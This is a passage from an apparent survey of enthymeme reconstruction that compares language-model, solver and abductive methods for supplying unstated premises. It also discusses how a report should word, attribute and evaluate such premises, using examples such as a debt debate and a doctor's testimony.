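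*Toward Enthymeme Reconstruction* (2025), by Trajano and colleagues, tests this method more fully. According to Panisson and Trajano's summary, language models were good at classifying incomplete arguments and could reconstruct them effectively even with half of the premises and conclusion missing. This is useful for recovering an argument's form, but it gives less assurance about details such as Mary's job, since a wrong job would fit the scheme equally well.

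An earlier system avoided this kind of guesswork because it wrote no premises. Delas, Plüss and Ruiz-Dolz (2024), in *An Argumentation Scheme-Based Framework for Automatic Reconstruction of Natural Language Enthymemes*, split 3,888 synthetic arguments covering 20 schemes into separate premises. One classifier sorted the premises by scheme. Another decided whether the two premises in every possible pair within a scheme came from the same argument.

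The evaluation used macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for matching and non-matching pairs. F1 combines precision (the share of accepted pairs that are right) with recall (the share of right pairs that the system accepts). The system scored 0.77 with a separate pair checker for each scheme and 0.78 with a single checker for all schemes. A baseline that skipped the sorting scored 0.51.

Sorting helped mainly by removing wrong pairs, which cut the number of candidates from about 320,000 to about 17,000. Recall was almost the same with and without it. The averages make the system look more accurate than it was, because non-matching pairs are plentiful and easy to reject. If nearly all the rejections were correct, the reported precision implies that only about four in ten accepted pairs belonged together, compared with about one in fifty for the baseline. Since the system paired existing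 premises and did not write missing ones, it could complete an argument only if someone had already added the missing premise to the collection.

### Searching for premises by abduction

Abduction reasons backwards from a claim to something that would support it. In the umbrella argument, the claim is *u* (take an umbrella) and the stated premise is *r* (the weather report predicts rain). One premise that could be added is *r → u*, because *u* doesn't follow from *r* alone ({r} ⊬ u) but does follow from the two premises together ({r, r → u} ⊢ u).

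To find that addition, a program needs a knowledge base, which is a store of statements that it may assume. Suppose the store contains these five:

- *r → u*: if the report predicts rain, take an umbrella.
- *r → w*: if the report predicts rain, you risk arriving at work wet.
- *w → u*: if you risk arriving at work wet, take an umbrella.
- *s → h*: if the report predicts sun, take a sun hat.
- *¬r*: the report does not predict rain.

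The program looks for sets of these statements that entail *u* when added to *r*. It finds {r → u} and the less direct {r → w, w → u}. The statement *¬r* also entails *u* when added to *r*, because in classical logic anything follows from a contradiction, so the program must require the premises to be consistent. It must also require each set to be minimal, meaning that every statement in it is needed, or it could add the irrelevant sun hat rule to every answer.

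*An Axiomatic Study of a Modular Evaluation of Enthymeme Decoding* (Ben-Naim, David and Hunter, 2025) places the same conditions on a proper argument, but also lets a program remove parts of what the speaker said. For example, someone might recommend a sun hat because the forecast is for sun and high temperatures. If the store contains a rule that needs only the sun, the program can drop the temperature and give a shorter argument.

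Abduction takes every premise it adds from a store that someone can inspect, so it can't invent any. The drawback, as Feng and Hunter point out, is that the store must already hold the right formulas, and the method includes no account of where they come from. A meteorological service might well maintain rules about rain, but it is much less likely that anyone had entered rules linking economic incentives to personal discipline before Dearden spoke on the radio.

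### Asking a language model and testing its answers

A language model can suggest premises on almost any subject, so Feng and Hunter use one in place of the knowledge base. Their method has four stages:

1. *Generating premises.* The model (DeepSeek v3.2) receives the stated premise and the claim, and writes a chain of short statements leading from one to the other. For instance, given that landfills smell and that they are a bad way to handle rubbish, it suggested that odour is a negative environmental impact. A longer version went through harmful gases, polluted air and damage to health.
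2. *Translating them into logic.* A parser turns each sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, and another program turns the graph into a formula. "The boy does not want to go" becomes `arg0(want, boy) ∧ ¬(arg1(want, go) ∧ arg0(go, boy))`, where `arg0` marks whoever acts and `arg1` marks what the action concerns. Tense, articles and the difference between singular and plural disappear.
3. *Matching similar expressions.* Ordinary logic treats "walk" and "move" as unrelated symbols. The program therefore turns each basic part of a formula back into a phrase and measures how similar the phrases are. A walking tiger and a moving tiger score about 0.85, and with a threshold of 0.6 the program gives them the same symbol. A separate model looks for contradictions, such as a tiger that is both walking and sleeping.
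4. *Solving.* A SAT solver, which determines whether a formula can be true at all, receives the premises together with the negation of the claim. If they cannot all be true, the claim follows.

The March 2026 paper tested this method on two datasets. Each item in the Argument Reasoning Comprehension Task (ARCT) has a premise, a claim and two candidate missing premises, only one of which makes the argument work. Items in the Abductive Natural Language Inference dataset (ANLI) have a similar format but use short stories. In one story, Jane teaches piano but spends the morning with coffee and a book. The right explanation is that none of her students had a lesson that day.

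The researchers also had the language model write its own chains of one to three steps. The table gives the share of 250 items for which the solver found that the claim followed, which was always the correct answer:

| Premises added | ANLI | ARCT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.496 | 0.276 |
| The dataset's own correct premise | 0.520 | 0.292 |
| One generated premise | 0.624 | 0.480 |
| Two generated premises | 0.660 | 0.496 |
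| Three generated premises | 0.716 | 0.560 |

Generated premises clearly helped, and longer chains helped more. But the gains should be read with caution, because even with no added premises the program found that the claim followed for about half of the ANLI items and more than a quarter of the ARCT items. These arguments are incomplete, so their claims should not follow from the stated premise alone. The likely cause is the relaxed matching. The formulas contain "and" and "not" but no "if … then", so a simple positive claim follows whenever each of its parts is close enough to something in the premises. The program can therefore treat similar wording as a logical connection. This may also explain part of the benefit of longer chains, because they contain more phrases to match and the model wrote them to lead up to the claim. The datasets' own premises, which are correct by definition, made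 almost no difference.

A useful test must also reject bad premises, so the researchers had the model write unhelpful chains too. With the best threshold for each class, the program's F1 for recognising helpful three-step chains was 0.67 on ANLI and 0.58 on ARCT. Its F1 for rejecting unhelpful ones was 0.75 and 0.72. The two classes were the same size, so a program that always answered "it follows" would also score 0.67 on the helpful chains, though it would score zero on the unhelpful ones. The method therefore distinguishes good premises from bad ones only weakly. Feng and Hunter note that they tested fixed candidates and did not evaluate unrestricted premise generation.

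*Identifying Implicit Premises for Logical Reconstruction of Argument Graphs* (Feng and Hunter, August 2026) applies the method to the Microtext corpus, 112 short argumentative texts in which experts had marked which statements support or attack others. The test used 420 pairs of statements, divided equally between support, contradiction and no relation, so guessing would be right about a third of the time. Accuracy was 0.426 without added premises and 0.512 with one. Accuracy peaked at 0.555 with a chain of four steps and fell slightly with a fifth.

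This time the researchers told the language model whether the premise supported or contradicted the claim, and they generated no premises for unrelated pairs. The scores therefore do not show that the method can work out how two statements are related. That matters less for a program that explains an existing argument graph, because an analyst has already drawn the links. But a model told to connect two statements will probably do so even if the analyst was wrong to link them. Although the model had the correct relations when it wrote the premises, the program still got about 45% of the relations wrong.

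### Reconstructing whole arguments

Other systems from 2026 start from ordinary text and recover the stated and unstated parts of an argument together. Pirozelli, Rocha and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM-Based System for Argument Mining*, use a language model to find the statements in a text, pick out the main conclusion and work backwards to the reasons for it. The system then generates plausible unstated premises for each link in the argument. In one example, a teacher will have to pass every student, because students who fail would leave and the college's board doesn't want to lose their fees. The system added the premises that the board will take measures to stop students failing and that the teacher has to do what the board wants. A reader might well object to the second premise, since teachers sometimes refuse.

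Two annotators rated the unstated premises in graphs of 42 short textbook arguments at 2.86 out of 3 on average, and gave the same rating 95% of the time. These ratings are encouraging, but they may not carry over to longer, less tidy arguments. Pirozelli and colleagues warn that the system sometimes adds trivial premises, and that its graphs vary considerably from one run to the next. Two people who submit the same text could therefore get different premises to dispute.

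GAAR, built by Ryu and colleagues, checks its own work more thoroughly. A language model looks for fallacies, then lists the stated and unstated premises. The program translates the list into logic, and a solver tests whether the conclusion follows and removes any premise that no proof uses. The program then translates the result back into English, and a language model checks whether it is accurate, complete and free of unnecessary premises. A version that fails goes back for revision with comments.

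GAAR, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, produced a logically valid argument every time, compared with 59.2% of the time for the same model without the surrounding program and 80.8% for GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting. The perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because GAAR normally keeps revising until the solver accepts the argument. A solver can verify that an argument is valid but not that it reflects what the author of the text meant, and GAAR's advantage in faithfulness to the original text was much smaller. When a language model compared the results in pairs, GPT-5.2 without GAAR won 48.8% of the comparisons that were not ties.

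### Why several completions can fit one argument

A project page for Université Côte d'Azur's *EXPLAINER* gives a simple case: "Don't buy this car, it consumes too much." The speaker may be thinking of the cost of fuel, of pollution, or of the inconvenience of frequent recharging. Write *c* for "the car consumes too much" and *d* for "don't buy it". Each reading adds two premises, and each invites a different reply:

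| What the speaker has in mind | Premises to add | A reply that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | It will cost too much to run. Don't buy a car that costs too much to run. | "I hardly ever drive." |
| Pollution | It will pollute too much. Don't buy a car that pollutes too much. | "I'd be replacing one that is far worse." |
| Inconvenience | It will need recharging too often. Don't buy a car that needs recharging too often. | "I can charge it at home and at work." |

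In all three cases *d* follows from *c*, the premises are consistent, and none is superfluous, so there is no logical reason to prefer one over another. Facts about the situation can rule some out. If the car runs on petrol, for example, the objection isn't about recharging. But it could still be about cost or pollution, and a buyer who answers the wrong one will not have dealt with the objection.

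Ben-Naim and colleagues propose six criteria for ranking rival completions of an argument. The criteria are whether the claim follows, whether confidence in the premises matches confidence in the claim, whether the premises are consistent, whether all of them are necessary, how close the completion stays to the original, and how much detail it gives. Their example is an argument that Bob is often happy because he is wealthy, is a researcher, makes people happy and has people around him who seem to love him. One completion keeps only the premise that he is a researcher and adds that researchers are often happy. Another keeps the affection he gives and receives, and adds that this usually makes people happy. A third relies on his wealth but states that he is not a researcher.

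The third completion contradicts the original, which is a good reason to rank it lower. The other two are harder to rank. The completion about research supports the claim with a confidence of 0.7, the same as the speaker expressed. The one about affection supports it with 0.95, which is more than the speaker expressed, but it keeps more of what the speaker said. The ranking depends on how much weight each criterion gets, which Ben-Naim and colleagues intend users to decide for their own purposes. They also assigned the confidence values by hand, so a program that used these criteria would need to estimate them.

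People have trouble with this task too. *The Problem of Missing Premises* separates whether an argument lacks a premise from which premise it lacks. The annotators of the tweets often disagreed on the first question, which for them was whether a tweet left out a premise or conclusion that took a stance on vaccination or immigration. Despite training and detailed guidelines, their agreement was 0.516 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some chose the same label for different reasons. The work was slow, at about 7.5 tweets an hour, and most annotators found more than two hours a day excruciating.

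In a follow-up study, *Interpretive Variation and Discourse Structure in Detecting Enthymemes in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) trained several models to predict the majority's answer. The fine-tuned models all levelled off at an F1 of about 0.67, regardless of which features or how much data they were given. A model trained to predict how the five votes on each tweet would divide predicted the majority answer just as well and captured the disagreement better. For a program that explains arguments, predicting that readers will disagree may be more useful than giving a definite yes or no, because it shows where a single completion of the argument is likely to mislead.

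### What the speaker meant and what the argument needs

Asking the speaker would show what they meant by the argument about the car, but an argument can also need a premise that the speaker never had in mind.

Suppose someone concludes that a tooth has to come out because a neighbour says so. Argument from expert opinion needs the premise that the neighbour is an expert on teeth, but the speaker may not believe that. Perhaps the neighbour had the same symptoms last year and lost a tooth. We can work out which premises the argument needs from the scheme and the logic, but to find out what the speaker meant, we have to look at the context, their other remarks and what they say when asked. A program that reports "the speaker assumes that the neighbour is a dental expert" has inferred what the speaker believes from what the scheme requires.

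Even when the speaker did have an unstated assumption in mind, it may not be the one that connects the premises to the conclusion. *The Problem of Missing Premisses* describes three types of implicit assumption that Robert Ennis distinguished in 1982. Backups support a stated premise, presuppositions are needed for a stated premise to make sense, and gap-fillers connect the premises to the conclusion. In the tooth example, the speaker might be relying on the backup that the neighbour said so only this morning, which supports the stated premise but doesn't help show that the neighbour is right.

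Many accounts of enthymemes expect the added premises to fix a flaw in the original argument. Paglieri and Woods (2010), in *Enthymemes*, object. They give more weight to parsimony (adding little) than to charity (making the argument as good as possible). They also argue that close attention to how people communicate removes much of the reason for reconstructing enthymemes, and that the listener's task is to interpret them. This is persuasive for a report of what someone said, because a program that adds premises charitably could credit a speaker with a better argument than they made. It is less persuasive for someone deciding whether to have a tooth out, who needs to know whether to trust the neighbour's opinion, whatever the speaker was thinking.

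The opposite mistake is to attribute to speakers a premise that is easier to attack than anything they believe. In the debt debate, it would be fair to report that argument b, read as an argument from established rule, needs disciplined saving to be an established rule, but not that Dearden assumes this, because the analysts chose the scheme. With language models, this mistake is easy to make. Feng and Hunter prompt theirs for what the argument needs, namely statements that lead from the premise to the claim, but the output is fluent English that readers could easily mistake for the speaker's own thoughts.

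### The premise that always closes the gap

Adding a conditional from the stated premises to the conclusion makes any argument valid. For example, "The cat is asleep, so Parliament should cut taxes" becomes valid if we add "If the cat is asleep, then Parliament should cut taxes". In general, if *P* stands for all the stated premises and *C* for the conclusion, then *P* and *P → C* together entail *C*. An earlier conference paper, *Enthymemes* (2006), raises the same objection to treating an enthymeme simply as an argument with a logical gap, because any proposition that makes the argument valid would fill the gap.

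The reader learns nothing new from the premise *P → C*. Someone who doubts that a sleeping cat is a reason to cut taxes will doubt the conditional for the same reason, and someone who accepts the reasoning already accepts the conditional.

The conditional *P → C* is also the weakest premise that completes the argument. If some set of premises *X*, added to *P*, entails *C*, then *X* on its own entails *P → C*. All three completions of the car argument therefore entail *c → d*, "if the car consumes too much, don't buy it". This conditional leaves out the cost, the pollution and the recharging, which are the only parts worth discussing. A program designed to assume as little as possible will tend to select it, hiding the ambiguity while appearing to resolve it.

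Plumer (2000), in *The paradoxical associated conditional of enthymemes*, argues that this conditional should never count as an unstated premise because it represents the whole argument rather than a component of it. If the step from *P* to *C* needed *P → C* as an extra premise, then the step from *P* and *P → C* to *C* would need another conditional, "if *P* and *P → C*, then *C*", and so on without end. Lewis Carroll described this regress in 1895.

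The rule T4 → T3 in argument b is a conditional of this kind, and so, as written, is *r → u* in the umbrella argument. The umbrella conditional seems informative only because people read it as a general rule that one should take an umbrella whenever the report predicts rain. The general rule also covers other days, so a reader can test it against them. It looks doubtful, for instance, on a day when you plan to stay at home.

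In one tweet that Pastor and Oostdijk analyse this way, the author writes that a woman got sick from the thing she had been vaccinated against, "ergo, its not a classic vaccine". The missing premise would only join these two statements if written in symbols, but Pastor and Oostdijk word it as a rule about *anyone* who gets sick from what they were vaccinated against. A reader can then object that long-established vaccines also fail to prevent some infections.

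But a general rule can cover more cases than the argument does. In Plumer's example, the government sells cheap water to many farmers in a region. Some other farmers there buy all their water elsewhere and still make a profit. The arguer concludes that any farmer in the region could do the same if the cheap water stopped. The arguer need not believe this of every region or resource, because prices and farms differ. A counterexample from another region would refute the general rule without weakening the argument.

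GAAR ran into this difficulty with an argument from a debate about abortion. The stated premises were that we allow contraception, that contraception prevents the development of a potential human being, and that abortion does too. The conclusion was that we should allow abortion. GAAR first added the general principle that if two practices both prevent such development and we allow one, we should allow the other. Its judge rejected this principle as too broad because it would also cover abstinence, which the original argument did not concern.

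The version it accepted has two narrower premises. The first is that if contraception and abortion both prevent the development of a potential human being, then they are relevantly similar in that respect. The second is that if they are relevantly similar in that respect and we allow contraception, then we should allow abortion. Together, they amount to "if the stated premises are true, then we should allow abortion", with "relevantly similar" as an intermediate step. This version is closer to the text than the principle it replaced, but it gives the reader less to test.

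Ryu and colleagues recommend adding such a connecting premise to arguments that are not deductive, so that a solver can handle them. This is a reasonable technical device as long as nobody presents the premise as a discovery about the argument. A program could catch the most obvious cases by flagging any added premise that contains only terms from the stated premises and the conclusion. It would flag the conditional about the cat but not "Birx is in a position to know about vaccines". It would also miss GAAR's final version, because "relevantly similar" is a new term, so a person would still have to notice that this version adds almost nothing.

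## Wording an unstated premise for different purposes

If argument b of the debt debate is read as an argument from established rule, it needs the unstated premise that disciplined saving is the established rule for the people under discussion. A program that finds this premise must still decide what to write about it.

Cerutti and colleagues propose wording an unstated premise according to the purpose of the text. A system that helps users improve their arguments and make them more explicit would add that it has no evidence for the premise. A system that reports a conversation could write that it assumes the premise holds, since the participants may already have known it. Cerutti and colleagues gave one sentence for each purpose, tested neither on readers, and said that generating text for unstated premises needs further research.

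### Two versions of argument b

With the speakers' words tidied up, the version for a user who is improving the argument reads:

> People need the discipline to save. Indeed, an economy that is to run smoothly has to give people incentives for certain kinds of behaviour, although we have no evidence that this is the established rule.

The version for a report of the broadcast changes only the ending:

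> People need the discipline to save. Indeed, an economy can run smoothly only if it gives people incentives for certain kinds of behaviour, and we assume this is the established rule.

The first version doesn't commit anyone to the premise. It shows users that something is missing and prompts them to look for a law, a custom or a widely accepted norm that ordinary people should save. If they find one, they can add it; otherwise, they may need a different argument.

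The second version commits the system to the premise. The reason for choosing it is that Fox and Dearden may both have known the premise, but the sentence doesn't mention them. "We" could mean the program, the analysts, the speakers or people in general. The reader also has less to do, because the argument now looks complete and only the word "assume" suggests that anything is open to question.

In both versions, "this" is unclear. It seems to refer to governments giving people incentives, but the missing premise is about people saving. A reader who checked whether governments usually offer incentives would be checking the wrong claim.

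The two endings are compatible, since one can assume something without evidence for it. A program could therefore combine them: "The analysis assumes, without evidence, that disciplined saving is the established rule for ordinary people."

### Where each version fails

The first version works badly for premises that everyone knows. It would turn the tooth example into "My dentist says this tooth has to come out, so it does, although we have no evidence that dentists are experts on teeth." A program whose graph contains nothing about dentists may have no such evidence, but the sentence sounds like a criticism of dentists, because people seldom mention a lack of evidence unless they doubt the claim.

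There would also be many of these warnings, since about two in five premises were unstated in the arguments that Ryu and colleagues reconstructed. A reader who has dismissed ten pointless warnings will probably also dismiss a useful one, such as the warning about the neighbour who is giving dental advice.

The second version has the opposite fault. "My neighbour says this tooth has to come out, and we assume that the neighbour is an expert on teeth" treats the argument's main weakness as a formality. In the debt debate the premise is less obviously wrong, but the two speakers hardly agreed on it. Dearden agreed with Fox only "in some ways", and in the graph his argument d is that people don't need this discipline at all. The two were discussing something close to whether ordinary people must live by a rule of thrift. A report that assumes they must takes Fox's side on that point, and a reader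 who didn't hear the programme can't tell that it has done so.

Macagno and Damele (2013), in *The Dialogical Force of Implicit Premises*, examine why people can leave a premise unexpressed and how they can do so strategically. Someone who expects an objection to a premise may do better to leave it out and carry on as if everyone agreed. If a report then records the premise as shared, it helps them avoid the objection. Macagno and Damele also connect taking things for granted with the straw man fallacy, in which someone attacks a distorted version of an opponent's view. The writer of a hostile summary could commit this fallacy by attributing to a speaker an assumption the speaker would reject.

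### Four different claims

Much of the difficulty comes from using one phrase for several claims that need different evidence. The table separates four of these claims. The division is an analysis of the problem, not a published proposal, and its wordings are untested.

| Claim | Possible wording | What would make it true | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stated | "Neither speaker said that disciplined saving is the established rule." | The transcript contains no such statement. | The transcript |
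| Assumed by the speakers | "Fox and Dearden both took it for granted that…" | Both believed it and relied on it. | Their other remarks, or their answers if someone asks |
| Assumed by the system | "This analysis treats it as true that…" | The program used the premise to reach its result. | Whether the result changes without it |
| No evidence found | "A search of the following sources found no evidence that…" | Someone searched and found nothing. | Where they looked, and whether such evidence would have been there |

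For argument b, only the first claim is clearly true, at least of the published excerpt. Nobody knows whether the second is. The third is false of the formal argument as it stands, because argument b reaches its conclusion without the extra premise. The fourth would require a search, whereas the example from Cerutti and colleagues shows only that the graph has no entry for the premise. A more accurate sentence would be:

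> If this is an argument from established rule, it also needs the premise that disciplined saving is the established rule for ordinary people, which neither speaker stated.

This would suit either purpose, because a user improving the argument will learn what to add, and a reader of the report won't think that Fox or Dearden held the view.

The "if" matters because Dearden may have moved from incentives to discipline with no unstated premise in mind. *Does the Traditional Treatment of Enthymemes Rest on a Mistake?* doubts that people leave premises unstated as often as the traditional approach supposes. In many real arguments, the conclusion seems to follow even though we cannot show that it follows logically.

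None of the four claims means that the premise is false. A program that has evidence against a premise should report that evidence. For example, if the neighbour is recorded as a plumber, the program should say so, because "no evidence that the neighbour is an expert" is a weaker statement.

### What the audience already knows

The wording should also depend on the reader's knowledge and the earlier conversation. Black and Hunter (2008), in *Using Enthymemes in an Inquiry Dialogue System*, show one way to represent them. They designed a dialogue between two programs, each of which holds its own beliefs. Each program also gives statements a score from 0 to 1 for how far it thinks it can use them as common knowledge with the other. Statements that score at least 0.5 make up its presumed shared knowledge, *K*. To send an argument with the premises *S*, the program removes everything in *K*:

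> premises sent = *S* \ *K*

In their example, a man wants to give his wife the umbrella argument, whose premises are *r* (the forecast) and *r → u* (the rule). Suppose he scores *r* at 0.2, because she may not have heard the forecast, and the rule at 0.9. He then mentions the forecast and leaves out the rule. If he thought she knew the forecast too, he would remind her to take the umbrella without giving either premise.

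The hearer tries to complete the argument using the premises she thinks she shares with the speaker. If she can't, she queries it, and he adds one premise at a time until she can. Both then revise their scores for what they share. The speaker lowers a premise's score if he had to add it and raises it if she accepted the argument without it. With steps of 0.1, a rule that started at 0.5 falls to 0.4 after one query, so he will state it next time.

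A later version of their framework, from 2012, draws on relevance theory, which holds that information is more relevant to people the more worthwhile conclusions they can draw from it and the less effort it takes to process. By this standard, the premise about the neighbour is worth printing because thinking about it may change the reader's mind, while the premise that dentists are experts on teeth can be left out.

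The 2008 design has a weakness that matters for reporting. The hearer sends a query only when she cannot complete the argument at all. In one of Black and Hunter's examples, she completes it with a different rule from the one the speaker left out. Similarly, if a speaker says "Don't buy this car, it consumes too much" and means the cost of fuel, the hearer could think of pollution and accept the argument. The speaker would then raise his score for the premise about cost, which she never considered. The fact that Dearden did not challenge a rule about thrift is therefore poor evidence that he shared it.

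Acceptance is also weaker here than usual, because a program "agrees" to an argument if it can complete it, whether or not it treats the premises as true. A single score for common knowledge similarly does not separate what people recognise from what they accept. A debt campaigner may know that many people regard thrift as a rule but think those people are wrong. A program that produces text for checking would need to record recognition and acceptance separately.

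Black and Hunter also model only the two participants, but a report has a reader as well. A student reading the transcript today may not know something that Fox and Dearden both knew in June 2012. The speakers' shared knowledge can justify saying that they both assumed a premise, but whether the report can leave the premise out depends on what the reader knows.

### Leaving out only what everyone has

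In *Uttering Only What is Needed*, Panisson and Bordini (2017) have programs leave out only information that the recipient is guaranteed to have. The programs belong to one organisation, whose software guarantees that they all have the same records and argument schemes. Suppose the organisation records that John is a doctor and that doctors know about cancer. A program arguing from John's testimony that smoking causes cancer sends only the premises that John asserted this and that the claim is about cancer. It also sends the scheme's name and the values of its variables, from which the recipient can rebuild the full argument exactly. Panisson and Bordini warn that without such safeguards, attributing unstated information to an arguer is "a dangerous form of inference".

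The message would suit a human reader rather badly, because it omits John's profession, the main reason to believe him, and includes the obvious premise that a claim about the causes of cancer is about cancer. The template that Panisson and Trajano use for the same kind of argument includes his profession and omits the obvious premise. Shared records are a good guide to what another program can look up, but not to what a person knows or wants to question.

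A follow-up paper, *Towards an Enthymeme-Based Communication Framework in Multi-Agent Systems* (Panisson, McBurney and Bordini, 2022), reports that this method made messages 45% to 51% shorter in two simulated scenarios. These figures measure traffic between programs, not whether people understand the shorter messages.

One scenario shows why a program should state its premises about the person it is dealing with. Bob, a patient of one hospital, collapses abroad, and Joe, a doctor at a second hospital, asks the first for Bob's records. The first hospital's program refuses. Because Joe belongs to a different organisation, the program can't treat its staff categories as shared knowledge, so it states the premise that Joe is a receptionist at an external hospital. Joe corrects the mistake, but the program refuses again because external doctors have no access either. Joe then explains that Bob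 is unconscious, which triggers an emergency rule, and he gets the records. If the program had left out the premise about Joe's role, he would have had no sign that it had his role wrong.

Earlier turns of a conversation can also make a premise look unnecessary. Panisson and colleagues note that programs could omit a premise that everyone has already accepted, but they advise repeating it for people when it links a new argument to an earlier one. Any label attached to the premise should be repeated with it. Otherwise, a text that first says "the analysis assumes that disciplined saving is the established rule" might later begin a sentence with "Since disciplined saving is the established rule", which presents the assumption as a fact.

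A system can also leave the premise unstated until the reader asks. *Argumentative Dialogue As Basis For Human-AI Collaboration* (Berman, 2024) describes a game in which a chatbot helps players guess whether someone is introverted from the music they listen to. The chatbot first makes a claim. If the player challenges it, the chatbot gives a fact, such as that the person likes high-energy music. It adds the linking premise only if the player doesn't understand. That premise, that people who like such music are more likely to be introverted, comes from the statistical model that made the prediction, so it reflects how the system reached its answer.

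This keeps the text short, but it relies on players noticing that they need the premise. As Berman points out, people fill such gaps without effort. When someone says "It's cold in here so let's close the window", nobody asks for the missing premise. But an AI system may not reason as people do, so a player may supply a premise that the system never used and see no reason to ask. It would be safer to show the system's premise from the start whenever it is likely to differ from the one a player would supply.

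Predicting that link is hard. Panisson and Trajano suggest that a language model can use its general knowledge to work out what people take for granted, and they see reasoning about other people's beliefs as a direction for future work. General knowledge may well be enough for dentists and teeth, but it is a much weaker basis for deciding what Dearden took for granted about saving.

### Who said what

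The merged text of the debt debate runs from Fox's warning about debt relief (T1) back through discipline (T2 and T3) and incentives (T4) to South Korea (T5). The chain is consistent and each statement in it is genuine, but nobody made the argument as a whole. If a program introduces the chain with "Fox argued that", it credits her with Dearden's points about incentives and South Korea. If it begins with "Dearden argued that", it credits Dearden, the director of the Jubilee Debt Campaign, with the claim that writing off debt might not help ordinary people, which he did not make in the excerpt.

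This problem is worse when a premise is unstated. A merged text might end with "and they assumed that disciplined saving is the established rule", but neither speaker made the argument that uses this premise, so neither can have assumed it for that purpose.

The graph's original format, the Argument Interchange Format, has one kind of node for statements and another for the inferences, conflicts and preferences that connect them. Cerutti and colleagues support an extension that also records the conversation itself. It adds the speech acts that introduce each statement, the links between one speech act and the next, and the places where one statement rephrases another. For T3, such a record could show that Fox put the point as a question and that Dearden replied "In some ways I agree with you". A program could then write:

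> Fox suggested that writing off debt might not help ordinary people, because it involves no discipline and people need discipline to save. Dearden partly agreed, saying that to run smoothly, an economy has to give people incentives for certain kinds of behaviour, and gave South Korea as an example. But he added that we have already written off massive debts, though not those of the people who most need relief.

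This version is about as long as the merged one and much fairer to both speakers. It also makes "not stated" easy to verify, since a premise is unstated if no speech act introduced it. However, it drops the analysts' judgement that Dearden's remark about incentives supports T3. If the text includes that judgement, it should credit the analysts. In the 2017 version of their paper, Cerutti and colleagues observe that sources are only part of an argument's provenance, which here also includes the people who drew the graph.

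Records of this kind also need a policy on commitment, meaning which statements a speaker has to defend. Black and Hunter hold speakers only to the premises they state. Panisson and colleagues hold a program that sends a shortened argument to the full one. The recipient marks every premise with the sender's name and adds a second mark to those it reconstructed from the scheme. That is reasonable for programs, because the sender built the full argument before shortening it. Fox and Dearden did not build their arguments from schemes, so Black and Hunter's policy is better for them. The second mark is still worth copying, because it keeps readers from mistaking a reconstructed premise for a quotation.

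### Arguing for a claim and explaining one

According to Douglas Walton, an argument gives reasons for a claim that the hearer doubts, whereas an explanation helps the hearer understand something they already accept as true. The same sentence can be either. "The tooth had to come out because the root was infected" is an argument if the patient suspects that the extraction was unnecessary, and an explanation if the patient accepts that it was necessary and wants to know what was wrong.

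How a text should handle an unstated premise depends on whether the text is an argument or an explanation. If an argument depends on a doubtful premise, the claim may lose its support, so the text should point the premise out. When a premise is missing from an explanation, the hearer still accepts the claim but may not understand it, so the text should supply the premise.

This helps to sort out the two versions of argument b. A user who wants to know whether people really need the discipline to save is looking for an argument, so it matters whether disciplined saving *is* the established rule. A reader who wants to know why Dearden partly agreed with Fox already accepts that he did and is looking for an explanation, so it matters whether Dearden *believed* it was the established rule, which he could have done even if it is false. The wording "we assume that this is the established rule"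 suits neither, because it gives the first reader no evidence and describes the system's assumption to the second instead of Dearden's.

A program can't determine from the formal argument whether a reader needs an explanation or an argument, because that depends on what the reader doubts. The need can also change partway through. In an example from Panisson and colleagues, a nurse tells two cancer patients, Bob and Alice, that smoking probably caused their illness. Neither disputes the diagnosis, so the nurse begins by explaining it. Bob has smoked for years and accepts what she says. Alice objects that she doesn't smoke. The nurse now has to argue for a premise she had treated as part of the explanation, so she points out that Alice has been breathing her husband's smoke for years.

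## Recording and choosing critical questions

When Alice, the patient, told the nurse that she doesn't smoke, she contradicted a premise of the nurse's argument. She could instead have asked how the nurse knew that smoking had caused her illness. That question may be the best reason to hesitate before believing the nurse, but it contradicts nothing, so a program that stores only arguments and attacks can't record it. The program needs a place to store the question and a rule for how to treat the argument until someone answers the question.

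### The default for an open question

This rule matters a great deal in the example of Mary, the doctor who asserts that smoking causes cancer. A program might be able to establish all four premises of the role-to-know argument based on her assertion but have no information about whether she is reliable.

In the model that Panisson and Trajano describe, a program's knowledge must support every premise of an argument and must also give a positive answer to every critical question attached to its scheme. Write Δ for the program's knowledge, *CQ* for the scheme's questions and θ for the values of the variables, such as Mary and doctor. The second condition is then:

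> for every question *q* in *CQ*, Δ ⊨ *q*θ

The sign ⊨ means that the knowledge on the left entails the statement on the right. The role-to-know scheme has four questions. Three of them repeat or nearly repeat premises, and the fourth is `reliable(Agent)`. The program's knowledge doesn't entail `reliable(mary)`, so the program can't accept the argument.

The program would reject the argument whether it had proof that Mary was unreliable or nobody had checked. A reader who learned only that the argument had been rejected could not tell which was the case.

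The rule suits a program that is about to act on an argument, such as one that controls access to medical records. It is too strict for most testimony, because people seldom have positive evidence that a speaker is reliable. A designer could relax it by adding a rule that doctors are reliable unless there is evidence to the contrary. Accepting the argument would then depend on the added rule, so the text would have to mention it.

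Gordon, Prakken and Walton (2007), in *The Carneades Model of Argument and Burden of Proof*, let designers choose the default separately for each question. Their model has three kinds of premise. An *ordinary premise* needs support from the start. An *assumption* holds until someone questions it, and then needs support. An *exception* describes a circumstance that defeats the argument only if someone establishes it.

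The model also tracks the status of each statement. A statement has the status "stated" once it appears in an argument and "questioned" once someone makes an issue of it. At some point somebody, such as a judge, may decide to accept or reject it. The program relies on an argument only if all its premises hold, according to these rules:

| Status of the statement | Ordinary premise | Assumption | Exception |
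|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | Holds if the statement is acceptable | Holds | Holds if the statement is not acceptable |
| Questioned | Holds if the statement is acceptable | Holds if the statement is acceptable | Holds if the statement is not acceptable |
| Accepted | Holds | Holds | Fails |
| Rejected | Fails | Fails | Holds |

"Acceptable" means that the arguments so far meet the proof standard for that statement. The last column looks reversed because the statement there would defeat the argument if established. If the exception is "Mary is not reliable", the argument stands unless someone establishes that.

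The next table shows both models applied to Mary, assuming that the other premises are established and that nobody has argued against her conclusion or offered evidence about her reliability.

| Treatment of Mary's reliability | Before anyone asks about it | After someone asks | Who must supply evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panisson model | Not accepted | Not accepted | The program, from its own knowledge |
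| Carneades, ordinary premise | Not accepted | Not accepted | Whoever relies on Mary |
| Carneades, assumption | Accepted | Not accepted | Whoever relies on Mary, once someone asks |
| Carneades, exception | Accepted | Accepted | Whoever doubts Mary |

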